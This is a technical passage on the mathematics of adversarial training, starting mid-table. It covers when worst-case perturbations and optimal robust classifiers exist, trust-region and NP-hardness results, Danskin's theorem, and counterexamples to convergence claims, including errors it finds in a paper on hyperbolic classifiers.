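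| 3 | −1.02 | no allowed point | – |

The midpoint, 1.937, keeps the original label. Halving the lower part gives 1.491, which changes the label. A search that stops there returns an inexact solution, because the score could have fallen to −0.142.

The error is small here but grows with the budget. With a budget of 1.5, the range runs from 1.128 to 6.132. Its midpoint already changes the label, with a score of −0.46, but the worst-case score is −1.09. The search stops at a logistic loss of 0.94, while the robust loss is 1.27.

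When the budget barely reaches the boundary, a search can also miss the label change. With a budget of 0.56, the label changes only for z0 between 1.294 and 1.369, which is about 5% of the range. Repeatedly halving the range gives guesses of 1.791, 1.445 and 1.272, all with the original label. The next guess has to be higher, so a rule that always moves down after a failure would never find the interval.

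Comparing scores solves both problems. The points at distance exactly α from x form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and both z0 and the score are linear functions on it. The lowest score for each z0 is therefore a convex function of z0, so any local minimum is the global one. A search that compares the scores at two guesses for z0 can discard the part of the range beyond the guess with the higher score, and it converges to the worst-case point. The search has to use the full score w*z, because the reduced objective w̌·ž leaves out the radius and the term w0z0, which change with z0. In the example with budget 0.7, maximising w̌·ž over all guesses would select z0 = 1.229, where the score is −0.127.

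No search is necessary, though, because the geodesic formula gives the right z0 along with the other coordinates.

### What "no solution" means

According to Theorem 4.1, one can "efficiently compute a solution to CERT or decide that no solution exists". If z0 is free, CERT always has a solution, because a worst-case point always exists. "No solution" must therefore refer to the absence of something else, and the paper contains three possibilities for what that is.

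One case is a guess outside the range, such as z0 = 3 in the table. No point within the budget has that coordinate, so CERT with z0 fixed has no solution. A different guess will give a solution.

The remark after the theorem describes a different failure, in which a particular guess may give no adversarial example that changes the classifier's prediction. This happens with the guess 1.937. CERT has a solution at this z0, but the solution keeps its label, and a better guess would have changed the label.

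A better guess doesn't help if the budget is smaller than the distance to the boundary, as with the budget of 0.5 in the worked example. In that case, the only thing missing is a point within the budget that changes the label.

The proof derives the direction for a given z0 but contains no test that separates these situations. For a correctly classified input, comparing α with the distance to the boundary shows whether a label-changing point exists. (The proceedings version prints this distance correctly, with asinh, so the sinh listed among the misprints in the previous section is not an error in the published paper.)

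Weber and colleagues ignore inputs for which their search finds no label change, so a bad guess and a budget that is too small have the same effect on training.

Another problem is that the paper's criterion for a label change compares the prediction at the new point with the prediction at x, not with the true label. If the classifier already gets x wrong, a changed prediction is correct but still counts as a successful attack. Suppose the example input has true label −1 and the weights are (−0.5, −1, −0.5). Its score is 0.40, so the classifier wrongly predicts +1. The adversary should raise the score further, but with the guess z0 = 1.1 and a budget of 0.7, the highest score available is −0.04. The prediction changes to −1, so the point meets the criterion even though the classifier now gets it right and the loss has fallen. Comparing the new prediction with the true label would rule this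 out. The exact worst-case point also avoids the problem, because its loss is never below that of the original input.

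## Existence theorems for other classifiers

The formulas for linear classifiers give a worst-case point explicitly, which proves that one exists. Most other classifiers have no such formula, but existence usually follows from the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a closed, bounded set in finite-dimensional space has a maximum. The points within distance ε of an input form such a set under any norm, even when each feature is also limited to a fixed range. The theorem gives no method for finding the maximum, and for some of the classifiers below no efficient method is known.

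### What the basic theorem needs

The proof uses the compactness of the set of allowed points, which means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. Some sequence of allowed points has losses that approach the supremum of the loss over the set. A subsequence converges to an allowed point, and because the loss is continuous, its value there equals the supremum.

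For curved spaces, compactness follows from the Hopf–Rinow theorem, which applies to connected spaces of finite dimension in which distance is the length of the shortest route. If such a space is complete, meaning that it has no missing points, then all its closed, bounded sets are compact. Hyperbolic space and the sphere are complete, so every continuous loss on them has a worst-case point within any budget.

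In the earlier example on the globe, an input at 30° north with a budget of 120° had its worst-case point at the south pole. If the pole is removed, the globe is no longer complete, and the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the highest loss but never reach it. *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) states the compactness property for any smooth finite-dimensional manifold with its geodesic distance, but this example shows that the manifold must also be complete.

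Compactness also fails for a strict budget, which excludes its boundary, and it can fail when inputs have infinitely many features. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on, and the adversary has an ℓ1 budget ε. The ℓ1 formula puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight, but here no weight is largest because each is smaller than the next. The adversary can therefore lower the score by amounts arbitrarily close to ε, but not by ε itself.

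With a Euclidean budget, a linear score of finite norm still has a worst case, because the adversary can move along w. Other continuous losses may not. For example, take this loss on perturbations of length at most 1:

loss(δ) = δ₁²/2 + 2δ₂²/3 + 3δ₃²/4 + …

It gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the adversary uses later and later features, but it never equals 1.

The loss may also jump, as long as it takes the higher value at the jump. Suppose a filter blocks suspicious inputs, and a blocked input has zero loss. The score is x, the input is at 2 with label +1, and the budget is 3. If the filter blocks every x below 0, the worst-case point is 0, where the logistic loss is about 0.69. If the filter also blocks 0, the loss approaches this value as x decreases to 0 but never reaches it, so there is no worst-case point.

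The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, jumps at the decision boundary but, as noted earlier, still has a worst-case point. Any loss on a decision tree's score has one too, because the tree produces only finitely many scores and therefore some perturbation within the budget must give the highest loss.

An input may have no smallest label-changing perturbation, depending on how the classifier labels points on its boundary. Suppose the score of a number x is x itself, and a score of zero counts as +1. An input of 2 then changes label when lowered by 2.1, 2.01 or 2.001, but not by 2. Counting zero as −1 fixes this for positive inputs but creates the same problem for negative ones. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, avoid the problem by assuming that any perturbation that reaches the boundary changes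 the label.

### Quadratic scores under an ellipsoidal budget

Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which a quadratic classifier is much more robust than a linear one. Each image contains either a vertical line (class +1) or a horizontal line (class −1). Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in class +1 and darker by a in class −1. The most robust linear classifier that labels every image correctly uses only total brightness. For 2 × 2 images with a = 0.05, a perturbation of Euclidean norm 0.1 changes the label it assigns.

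A quadratic score can use the direction of the line instead. For example, (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right) equals 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. Each line image is 0.71 from the decision boundary.

In general, a quadratic score has the form xᵀAx + w·x + b. Under the ellipsoidal budget δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε², the substitution δ = Σ^(1/2)u from the linear case turns the ellipsoid into a ball. The adversary then has to solve:

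minimise uᵀMu + 2g·u over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

where M = yΣ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2) and g = yΣ^(1/2)(Ax + w/2)

Optimisation researchers call this the trust-region problem, because it is one step of a method that trusts a quadratic approximation only within a certain distance. The quadratic may curve downwards in some directions, so a search that moves downhill can stop at a local minimum. But as *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) recounts, Gay, Sorensen and Moré established exact conditions for the global minimum in the early 1980s, and Moré extended them to general quadratic constraints in 1993. For a ball, u is a worst-case perturbation exactly when there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that:

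- (M + λI)u = −g
- M + λI has no negative eigenvalues
- λ = 0 unless u uses the whole budget

As in the moved-mass problem, the adversary searches over one number, here λ. Raising λ shortens the solution u of the first equation, so the adversary raises λ until u fits the budget.

The exception is the hard case. Suppose that M has a negative eigenvalue, so the score curves downwards most steeply along some direction. In the hard case, g has no component along any such direction, and the first equation may not determine how far to move along it. The score x₁² − x₂² with a Euclidean budget of 1 shows what can happen to inputs with label +1:

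| Input | Score before | λ | Worst-case point | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 2 | (2, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) or (0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |

Both inputs meet the definition of the hard case. The first row is the numerical example in *Implicit regularity and linear convergence rates for the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021), restated for a classifier. This example shows that the equation can still give the full answer in the hard case.

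In the second row, λ has to be 1, and the equation for the second feature becomes 0 = 0. A solver that sets this feature's change to zero returns (0.5, 0), where the score is 0.25, and misses the label change. The correct solution spends the rest of the budget on the second feature, in either direction. Moving the input to (1, 0.01) makes the upper point the only worst case, and moving it to (1, −0.01) makes the lower one the only worst case. (Such ties matter for Danskin's theorem, a result about gradients that convergence proofs for adversarial training use.)

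### Quadratic scores over a box

Replacing the ellipsoid with a box makes the same quadratic problem NP-hard. A reduction from max-cut shows this. Max-cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

Give each node i a feature x_i, and let the score be the sum of x_i x_j over all links. The input is zero in every feature and has label +1, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1. If all features but one stay fixed, the score is linear in the remaining one, so the adversary can move that feature to −1 or 1 without raising the score. Some worst-case point therefore has every feature at −1 or 1. Each link then contributes −1 if its ends differ and +1 if they agree, which gives:

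lowest score = number of links − 2 × (largest number of links between the two groups)

An efficient method for finding the worst-case point would therefore solve max-cut. For three nodes all linked to each other, at most two of the three links can run between groups, and the lowest score is −1.

The trust-region problem still gives a bound. A ball of radius √3 contains the three-feature box, and the lowest score in that ball is −1.5. If the classifier has an offset of 2, this bound shows that no allowed point changes the label.

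Some problems that combine a ball with linear constraints remain solvable. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) gives an exact test for the global minimum under a condition on dimensions. Roughly, the quadratic must have more independent directions of lowest curvature than the linear constraints restrict. A box that limits every feature restricts all directions, so it can't meet this condition.

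### Perturbations in a kernel's feature space

A kernel classifier scores an input by its similarity to stored training points:

f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + a_n k(x_n, x)

Here k is a similarity function, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), and the score may include an offset. Every kernel corresponds to a map φ from inputs into a feature space, often infinite-dimensional, in which k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The score is linear in φ(x) even when it is highly nonlinear in x.

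Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary add a perturbation d with ‖d‖ ≤ δ to φ(x) instead of to x. The Euclidean formula then works as it does for linear classifiers:

lowest signed score = yf(x) − δ‖f‖, where ‖f‖² is the sum of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j

For squared error, the worst-case loss is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)². This makes the training problem convex, and repeatedly fitting a weighted kernel ridge regression solves it.

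If a real input x′ satisfies ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ δ, then d = φ(x′) − φ(x) is an allowed perturbation, so the closed form is an upper bound on the loss at every such x′. The bound is exact for the linear kernel because φ(x) = x, but for other kernels φ(x) + d may not correspond to any input.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input feature, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, and the score exp(−x²) − 0.5. The input 0 has label +1 and score 0.5. With δ = 0.6, the feature-space adversary lowers the score to −0.1, which changes the predicted label. But the real inputs within this feature-space distance lie between −0.45 and 0.45, and all score at least 0.32. No real input maps to the worst-case feature vector, 0.4φ(0), because it has length 0.4 and k(x, x) = 1 implies that every real input's feature vector has length 1. The closed form therefore gives an invalid solution if the adversary has to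 supply a real input.

Ribeiro and colleagues list, for several kernels, a radius around the input within which the bound applies. For the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels, their table has 2 − δ, but their definition of distance gives 2 − δ². With δ = 0.6, the printed Gaussian radius is 0.60 instead of 0.45, so it includes inputs that the bound doesn't cover.

The Gaussian kernel also shows why the Hopf–Rinow theorem requires distance to be measured along routes within the space. Distance in feature space is measured along a straight line that can leave the set of inputs, like a line through the globe, and any two inputs are less than √2 apart. With δ = 1.5, every real number is within the budget. The set of real numbers is closed and bounded in this distance but not compact, and the score exp(−x²) − 0.5 approaches −0.5 as x grows without reaching it. No real input attains the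 worst case, although the feature-space problem still has a worst-case point, with a score of −1.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network computes its score from weighted sums and the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The score is continuous, so a worst-case point exists under any norm budget. It is also piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions where the score is linear. The linear formula is exact if the whole budget lies within one region, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

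The score 1 + 0.5x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) has two regions, which meet at x = 0.5. For an input at 0 with label +1:

| Budget | Point from the linear formula | Score there | True worst case | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

With a budget of 1, the formula moves the input in the wrong direction and misses a label change.

Minimising a linear score over the part of a norm ball inside one region is a convex problem, so one could solve each region separately. But n hidden units can divide the space into as many as 2ⁿ regions, and no efficient method works for all networks unless max-cut can be solved efficiently. A network with one hidden layer can compute |x_i − x_j| as ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i). If its score is a constant minus the sum of these terms over all links, the ℓ∞ adversary from the box example again has to find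 the largest cut.

### Worst-case distributions

A budget can also limit how far the adversary shifts the whole data distribution, instead of limiting each input separately. With a Wasserstein budget θ of order p, the adversary may move any share of the data any distance, provided that the average of (distance)^p is at most θ^p. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove a dual formula. For N training points it reads:

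worst-case average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λθ^p + average over i of sup over x′ of ( loss(x′) − λ d(x_i, x′)^p ) ]

This is the dual for moved mass, with training points in place of pixels, and the solution has the same structure. If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one training point between two destinations and moves the others whole. In the three-pixel example, pixel 1 was the one that split.

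Gao and Kleywegt's conditions for existence depend on the loss's growth rate, meaning its size relative to (distance)^p far from the data. If the loss grows faster than any multiple of (distance)^p, the worst-case average loss is infinite. If the optimal multiplier λ is greater than the growth rate, the penalty λ(distance)^p outweighs the loss gained from very long moves, and a worst-case distribution exists, provided that closed, bounded sets of inputs are compact. If λ equals the growth rate, existence depends on whether the best moves at that λ can use up the budget.

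All of these cases appear with the score x, label +1 and θ = 1:

| Loss | Order p | All data at | Worst-case average loss | Worst-case distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hinge | 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | all data move by 1 |
| hinge | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | a quarter of the data moves by 2 |
| exponential | 1 or 2 | 2 | infinite | none |
| hinge, inputs limited to −3 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | a fifth of the data moves by 5 |

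In the first row, the adversary can keep raising the average loss by moving a smaller share of the data farther. Moving a tenth of the data by 10 gives an average loss of 0.9, and moving a hundredth by 100 gives 0.99, but no distribution gives 1. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a similar example in which a sequence of two-point distributions approaches the worst case. A worst-case distribution does exist when the range of the inputs is limited, as in the last row.

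With p = 1, the logistic loss has no worst-case distribution if inputs are unbounded and w ≠ 0. Its slope approaches 1 for very low signed scores but never reaches it, so a longer move always gains more per unit of budget. The worst-case average loss is the ordinary average plus θ‖w‖*. Adversarial training with a separate budget for each input does not produce this norm penalty outside the loss function.

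The growth condition also shows a misprint in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022). The paper quotes a known formula for linear regression, in which the worst-case average squared error is (root mean squared error + √ε‖w‖*)², but it defines the transport cost as distance. Squared error grows faster than distance, so under that definition the worst case would be infinite for any w ≠ 0. The formula is correct if the cost is squared distance.

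### Does a best robust classifier exist?

Even when every inner maximisation has a solution, there may be no classifier that achieves the lowest possible robust loss. For example, if the training data are separable and the budget is below the margin, doubling the weights of a linear classifier that separates the perturbed data lowers its robust logistic loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero.

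For the 0–1 loss and a finite training set, any given family of classifiers has a member with the fewest robust errors, because the number of errors is a whole number. Existence is harder to prove for a continuous data distribution with no restriction on the classifier. Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier is optimal because it gives each input its more likely label. Labels can't be chosen point by point when there is an adversary, because the label at one point affects the robust loss of every input within the budget of that point.

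This problem has two versions. In the closed-ball model, the adversary may move an input by at most ε, as in the budget defined here. In the open-ball model, the move must be shorter than ε.

The optimal robust error can differ greatly between the two models. Suppose half the data are at −1 with one label, half are at 1 with the other, and ε = 1. In the open-ball model, the adversary's two intervals don't overlap, so a classifier that splits the line at 0 has zero robust error. In the closed-ball model, both intervals contain 0, so whichever label the classifier gives that point, the adversary can make it mislabel one of the two groups. The optimal robust error is then one half. García Trillos and colleagues give this example and note that the two models have the same optimal error for any other positive ε.

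The closed-ball model also has a measurability problem. The robust error is the probability of drawing an input that the adversary can get misclassified, and probabilities are defined only for measurable sets. These are usually the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by countable unions, intersections and complements. In the open-ball model, the inputs from which the adversary can reach a set A form a union of open balls, which is open and therefore Borel. A union of closed balls around the points of a Borel set may not be Borel, so the robust error may be undefined.

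García Trillos and colleagues solve this by extending the data distribution to the universally measurable sets, a larger class of sets to which every probability distribution can assign a probability. They also remark that in ordinary n-dimensional space these are exactly the Lebesgue-measurable sets. The remark is too broad, because every subset of a set of zero volume is Lebesgue measurable, while a distribution concentrated on that set may leave some of its subsets without a probability.

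### Existence proofs in the two models

Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal robust classifier exists for two-class problems in the open-ball model, under technical conditions on the space and the distribution. They start from the fact that the robust error equals the ordinary error plus the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies closer than ε to the other class's region. This probability acts like a perimeter because it measures how much data lies along the boundary.

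The proof restores the compactness that infinite-dimensional problems lack:

1. Take a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the lowest possible value, and write each as a function that is 1 on one class and 0 on the other.
2. Allow all functions with values between 0 and 1. Some subsequence then converges in a weak sense, which means that its averages over regions converge.
3. Show that the robust error can't jump upwards in the limit, so the limiting function is optimal.
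4. Cut this function at a level t, giving label 1 wherever it is at least t. For almost every t, the result is again optimal.
5. Correct the classifier on a set of probability zero. The ordinary error ignores such sets, but an adversary can exploit even a single mislabelled point.

The optimal classifier need not be unique. Bungert and colleagues place four data points at (±ε, ±ε) and give opposite corners the same label. The four open balls don't overlap, so every classifier that labels them correctly has zero robust error, whatever labels it assigns elsewhere. Neighbouring closed balls touch, and at each point of contact one of the two neighbouring data points can be attacked. At least two of the four data points are then vulnerable, so the lowest robust error rises from zero to one half.

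García Trillos and colleagues extend the existence result to any number of classes. They first prove that an optimal Borel classifier exists in a third model, which penalizes the adversary for changing the data distribution, if bounded sets of inputs have compact closures. When moves within ε carry no penalty and longer moves are impossible, one such classifier is also optimal in the closed-ball model. For all but countably many values of ε, the two ball models have the same lowest error, and every solution of the closed-ball model also solves the open-ball model.

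These classifiers may assign probabilities to labels, and the loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Using probabilities doesn't lower the optimal error with two classes, but it can with three. For example, three equally likely data points, one from each class, could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With ε = 1.1, the balls of radius ε around any two of the points overlap, but no point lies in all three balls.

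A classifier that assigns each point a single label leaves at least one data point open to attack for each overlap. At least two of the three data points are therefore vulnerable, so the robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that gives each of the two competing labels probability 1/2 in every overlap has a robust error of only 1/2.

### Results from 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, rely on Bungert and colleagues for existence in the open-ball model and bound how far the optimal robust classifier's boundary can lie from the Bayes boundary. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth in a sense that depends on the norm. Both bounds hold within a bounded region for a budget in any norm, provided that the Bayes classifier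 is unique and clearly better than the alternatives near its boundary.

An earlier bound in Morris and Murray (2024), *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) for d features. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, and ignoring constants, that is 0.96, whereas √ε is 0.1. The new result also covers finite samples, but the number of samples it requires grows as ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and C = 2, this is 10²⁰ samples, so the finite-sample guarantee is practical only with very few features.

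Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, study an adversary that randomises, choosing for each input a probability distribution over the points within the budget. An optimal randomised adversary exists if the classifier's output is continuous and every closed, bounded set in the input space is compact. If the output may be discontinuous, they restrict the adversary to probability densities, and then there is usually no optimum, because a density can concentrate more and more tightly around the best point but can't put all its probability there.

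It can also be harder to prove that an optimal classifier exists when the adversary is weaker. In one variant, an attack counts only if a random perturbation changes the label with a probability above some threshold. Morris and Murray noted in 2024 that nobody had proved existence for this variant, although there was a proof for a modified version of its loss.

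## Convergence proofs for adversarial training and their counterexamples

Several published proofs conclude that adversarial training converges to a robust classifier, but some fail even when the adversary finds an exact worst-case point in every round.

### Danskin's theorem

Lowering the robust loss requires knowing how it changes with the weights. The worst-case point also moves when the weights change, but a theorem John Danskin published in the 1960s shows that this movement can be ignored when calculating how the loss changes.

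Let L(w, z) be the loss at an allowed point z when the weights are w. Suppose that L and its gradient with respect to w are continuous, and that the allowed points form a compact set. If the weights move in a direction v, then:

rate of change of the robust loss = max over all worst-case points z* of v·∇L(w, z*)

If there is only one worst-case point, the gradient of the robust loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point. The closed form for a Euclidean budget gives the same answer. Differentiating h(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₂) with respect to w gives h′ times yx − εw/‖w‖₂, which equals h′ times y(x + δ), where δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂ is the worst-case perturbation.

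The theorem requires a true maximiser. Suppose the score is wx with w = 1, the training point is 2 with label +1, and the budget is 1.5. The worst-case point is 0.5, where the hinge loss is 0.5. A search that stops at 1.2 finds a loss of zero and a gradient of zero, so the learner makes no update. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that a suboptimal inner solution can produce a zero direction, which stops gradient descent.

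Attacks on networks usually find only a local maximum of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to training with projected gradient descent, but that such training works well in practice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) offers a partial justification. A local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of allowed points, and the theorem applies to that set. The resulting step lowers the loss against an adversary confined to the smaller set, but the loss outside that set may be higher and may even rise.

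### Several worst-case points

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also derives the corollary that if the gradient at any one worst-case point is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) refutes the corollary with a counterexample in which such a step raises the robust loss at every learning rate.

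The corollary omits the maximum over worst-case points in Danskin's formula. A step that lowers the loss at one worst-case point may raise it at another, which raises the robust loss because that is the maximum over all allowed perturbations.

This can happen even with a linear classifier and a single training point. Take x = (1.5, 0) with label +1, weights w = (1, 0), no offset, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The adversary lowers the first feature to 0.5. The second feature has weight zero, so the adversary can set it to anything between −1 and 1. As long as w₁ is positive, the closed form gives:

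lowest score within the budget = 1.5w₁ − (|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.5w₁ − |w₂|

For a positive training point, a gradient step adds a positive multiple η of the chosen worst-case point to the weights. Its effect depends on which point the adversary returned:

| Worst-case point | New weights | New lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (1 + 0.5η, η) | 0.5 − 0.75η |
| (0.5, −1) | (1 + 0.5η, −η) | 0.5 − 0.75η |
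| (0.5, 0) | (1 + 0.5η, 0) | 0.5 + 0.25η |

With either of the first two points, the robust loss rises no matter how small the step is. Code that applies the ℓ∞ formula with sign(0) = 0 happens to return the third point, which is safe here.

Exact ties are rare for arbitrary weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. With w = (1, 0.001), the worst-case point is unique, so Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step helps, but η has to be below about 0.0027. Training can easily reach such weights because an ℓ∞ budget pushes weights towards zero, as the comparison with the lasso showed.

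For linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as the logistic or hinge loss, training can still converge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. The gradient at any worst-case point is then a subgradient of the robust loss, which is the slope of a plane that touches the loss's graph at w and never rises above it. A small enough subgradient step moves the weights closer to any weights with a lower robust loss, even if the step raises the robust loss. In the example, the step to (1 + 0.5η, η) reduces the distance to the better weights (2, 0) whenever η is below 0.8. With suitably shrinking steps, subgradient descent converges to the lowest robust loss if some weights attain it. Networks have no such guarantee because their loss isn't convex in the weights.

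Latorre and colleagues propose a repair, Danskin's Descent Direction, which computes several adversarial examples for each input and combines their gradients to approximate the steepest descent direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that the method uses finitely many worst-case points, although there can be infinitely many. Two are enough in the linear example, because the average of the gradients at (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) is the gradient at (0.5, 0), which lowers the robust loss. However, Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why.

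### Alternating best responses

The learner could fit the best classifier to the current perturbed points instead of taking a small step. The adversary would then perturb the original data again, against the new classifier. Balcan and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* that alternating these exact best responses can fail to converge even for linear models.

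The earlier Gaussian example has one strong feature of mean 2 and a hundred weak features of mean 0.2. The ℓ∞ budget here is 0.5, and the learner starts with positive weights on all features. Its best response is to make the weights proportional to the perturbed means.

1. The adversary lowers every mean by 0.5 in the positive class. The strong mean becomes 1.5 and each weak mean becomes −0.3.
2. The learner fits these means, so the weak features get negative weights.
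3. The adversary now raises the weak means by 0.5 to 0.7, because that hurts a classifier with negative weights. The strong mean is again 1.5.
4. The learner gives the weak features positive weights, and the cycle starts again.

Neither classifier in the cycle is robust:

| Weights (strong feature, each weak feature) | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.3) | 81% | 100% |
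| (1.5, 0.7) | 0.9% | 99.6% |
| (1, 0), the best robust classifier | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The best robust classifier is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. For the learner to keep zero weights on the weak features, the adversary must lower their means by exactly 0.2, to zero. At zero weight, all shifts of those features between −0.5 and 0.5 are equally bad for the learner, so the adversary has no reason to choose −0.2. The alternating procedure also never reaches zero weight on these features.

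Gradient steps avoid the large swings. The weak weights still cross zero repeatedly, but small steps keep them close to it, and shrinking steps make them converge.

### Three claims about hyperbolic training

In the original version of their paper, Weber and colleagues make three claims about training a linear classifier in hyperbolic space. In the first claim, γ is the margin to be reached, and in the other two it is the largest margin that any classifier achieves on the training data.

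- Plain gradient descent may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with γ.
- Gradient descent on adversarial examples reaches a margin of γ/cosh(α) in a number of steps polynomial in cosh(α)/sinh(γ).
- Refitting the classifier in every round to all original and perturbed points may take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension d.

The example for plain gradient descent has two training points: (1, 0, …, 0), with label +1, and (−1, 0, …, 0), on the lower sheet of the hyperboloid, with label −1. The weights have the form (a, √(a² + 1), 0, …, 0), which gives a margin of asinh(a). In the proof, a starts at zero and rises by at most 1 per step, so the margin after t steps is at most asinh(t). A margin of 10 would take at least 11,013 steps.

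The proof recomputes the second weight from the first after each step, whereas the algorithm divides both by the same number. This division makes *a* grow faster, but under the logistic loss in the appendix, *a* still eventually grows by a roughly constant amount per step. The exponential lower bound therefore holds for this example.

However, the example is unusual because its two training points have the same signed score under every w and so amount to a single point. The learner can move the boundary arbitrarily far from them, so there is no largest margin to converge to. If both classes lie on one bowl, the margin is at most half the distance between the closest pair with opposite labels. The theorem does not establish that gradient descent is slow on such data.

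Weber and colleagues use the same two points for full retraining. They consider classifiers w = (sinh ε, cosh(ε) v), where v is a unit vector in d dimensions and the margin is only ε. The adversary moves the positive point by α in the direction v. The learner can answer with another classifier of the same poor margin, provided that its direction v′ satisfies:

v·v′ < tanh(ε)/tanh(α)

The new classifier then labels all the earlier perturbed points correctly, so retraining can continue until the learner runs out of directions. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the directions must be at least 77.5° apart, so only four fit in a plane. In 1,000 dimensions, a lower bound from coding theory gives about 370 billion directions, ignoring the bound's correction term.

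The result concerns the worst case over all separating classifiers the learner might choose. It does not cover a learner who picks the maximum-margin separator in each round. It is also weak in two dimensions, where hyperbolic embeddings already fit trees well.

### The margin after perturbation

The polynomial-time claim depends on the bound in Lemma 4.5, that the largest-margin classifier has a margin of at least γ/cosh(α) on the perturbed points. The geodesic formula gives an exact worst-case margin of γ − α.

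| γ | α | Margin in the lemma | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.39 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.94 | 2 |

A negative margin means the best classifier misclassifies a perturbed point. The lemma's bound holds for some large margins, as in the last row, but it is too high at every positive budget when the margin is below about 2.6.

The proof, in Appendix E, has three errors:

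- It takes the perturbed point to be on the wrong side of the boundary, then bounds the absolute value of its signed distance. Distance past the boundary therefore counts as margin.
- It writes |w*x| as the Minkowski lengths of w and x multiplied by the cosh of an angle. For a point on the boundary, the left side is 0 but the right side is at least 1 when both lengths are 1.
- Before the budget enters the calculation, the proof has a lower bound of asinh(sinh(γ)|x̃|/|x|), where x̃ is the perturbed point. Every point in the Lorentz model has Minkowski length 1, so this bound is simply γ. At that stage the proof implies that no perturbation ever reduces the margin.

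With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.75, a linear classifier may be unable to separate the data. For example, suppose a geodesic contains a negative training point at −0.5 and a positive one at 0.5, and the boundary crosses it at right angles at 0. The adversary moves the positive point to −0.25 and the negative one to 0.25, so the labels of the original and perturbed points along the geodesic are −, +, −, +. A hyperbolic hyperplane crosses a geodesic at most once unless it contains the whole geodesic, so no linear classifier gets all four points right.

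### The polynomial rate

Replacing the lemma with the correct margin does not fix the convergence proof for adversarial gradient descent, because the proof has other gaps that would remain even if α were well below γ.

Weber and colleagues assume that the weights and all inputs have bounded length. They divide the score by 2R, where R is the product of the two bounds, before computing the logistic loss. The scaled score therefore always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the loss between about 0.47 and 0.97. This contradicts their theorem that the loss tends to zero. Their polynomial-time proof also relies on the loss falling to a threshold of at most 0.17, which is impossible under these assumptions.

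The rate also has a problem. The standard Euclidean argument compares the current weights with a reference classifier whose weights grow as ln t, and obtains a loss of order (ln t)²/t after t steps. The hyperbolic loss depends on the asinh of the score, so the reference weights have to grow as sinh(ln t), which is about t/2. The bound on the loss then contains sinh²(ln t)/t, which is about 250 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing. In the next proof, Weber and colleagues replace sinh²(ln t) with the much smaller (ln t)², which reverses the direction of the inequality.

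The argument also requires the loss to be convex for misclassified points. With asinh, the logistic loss grows only logarithmically for badly misclassified points, so it is not convex there. In the scaled units, the loss is non-convex for scores below about −0.43.

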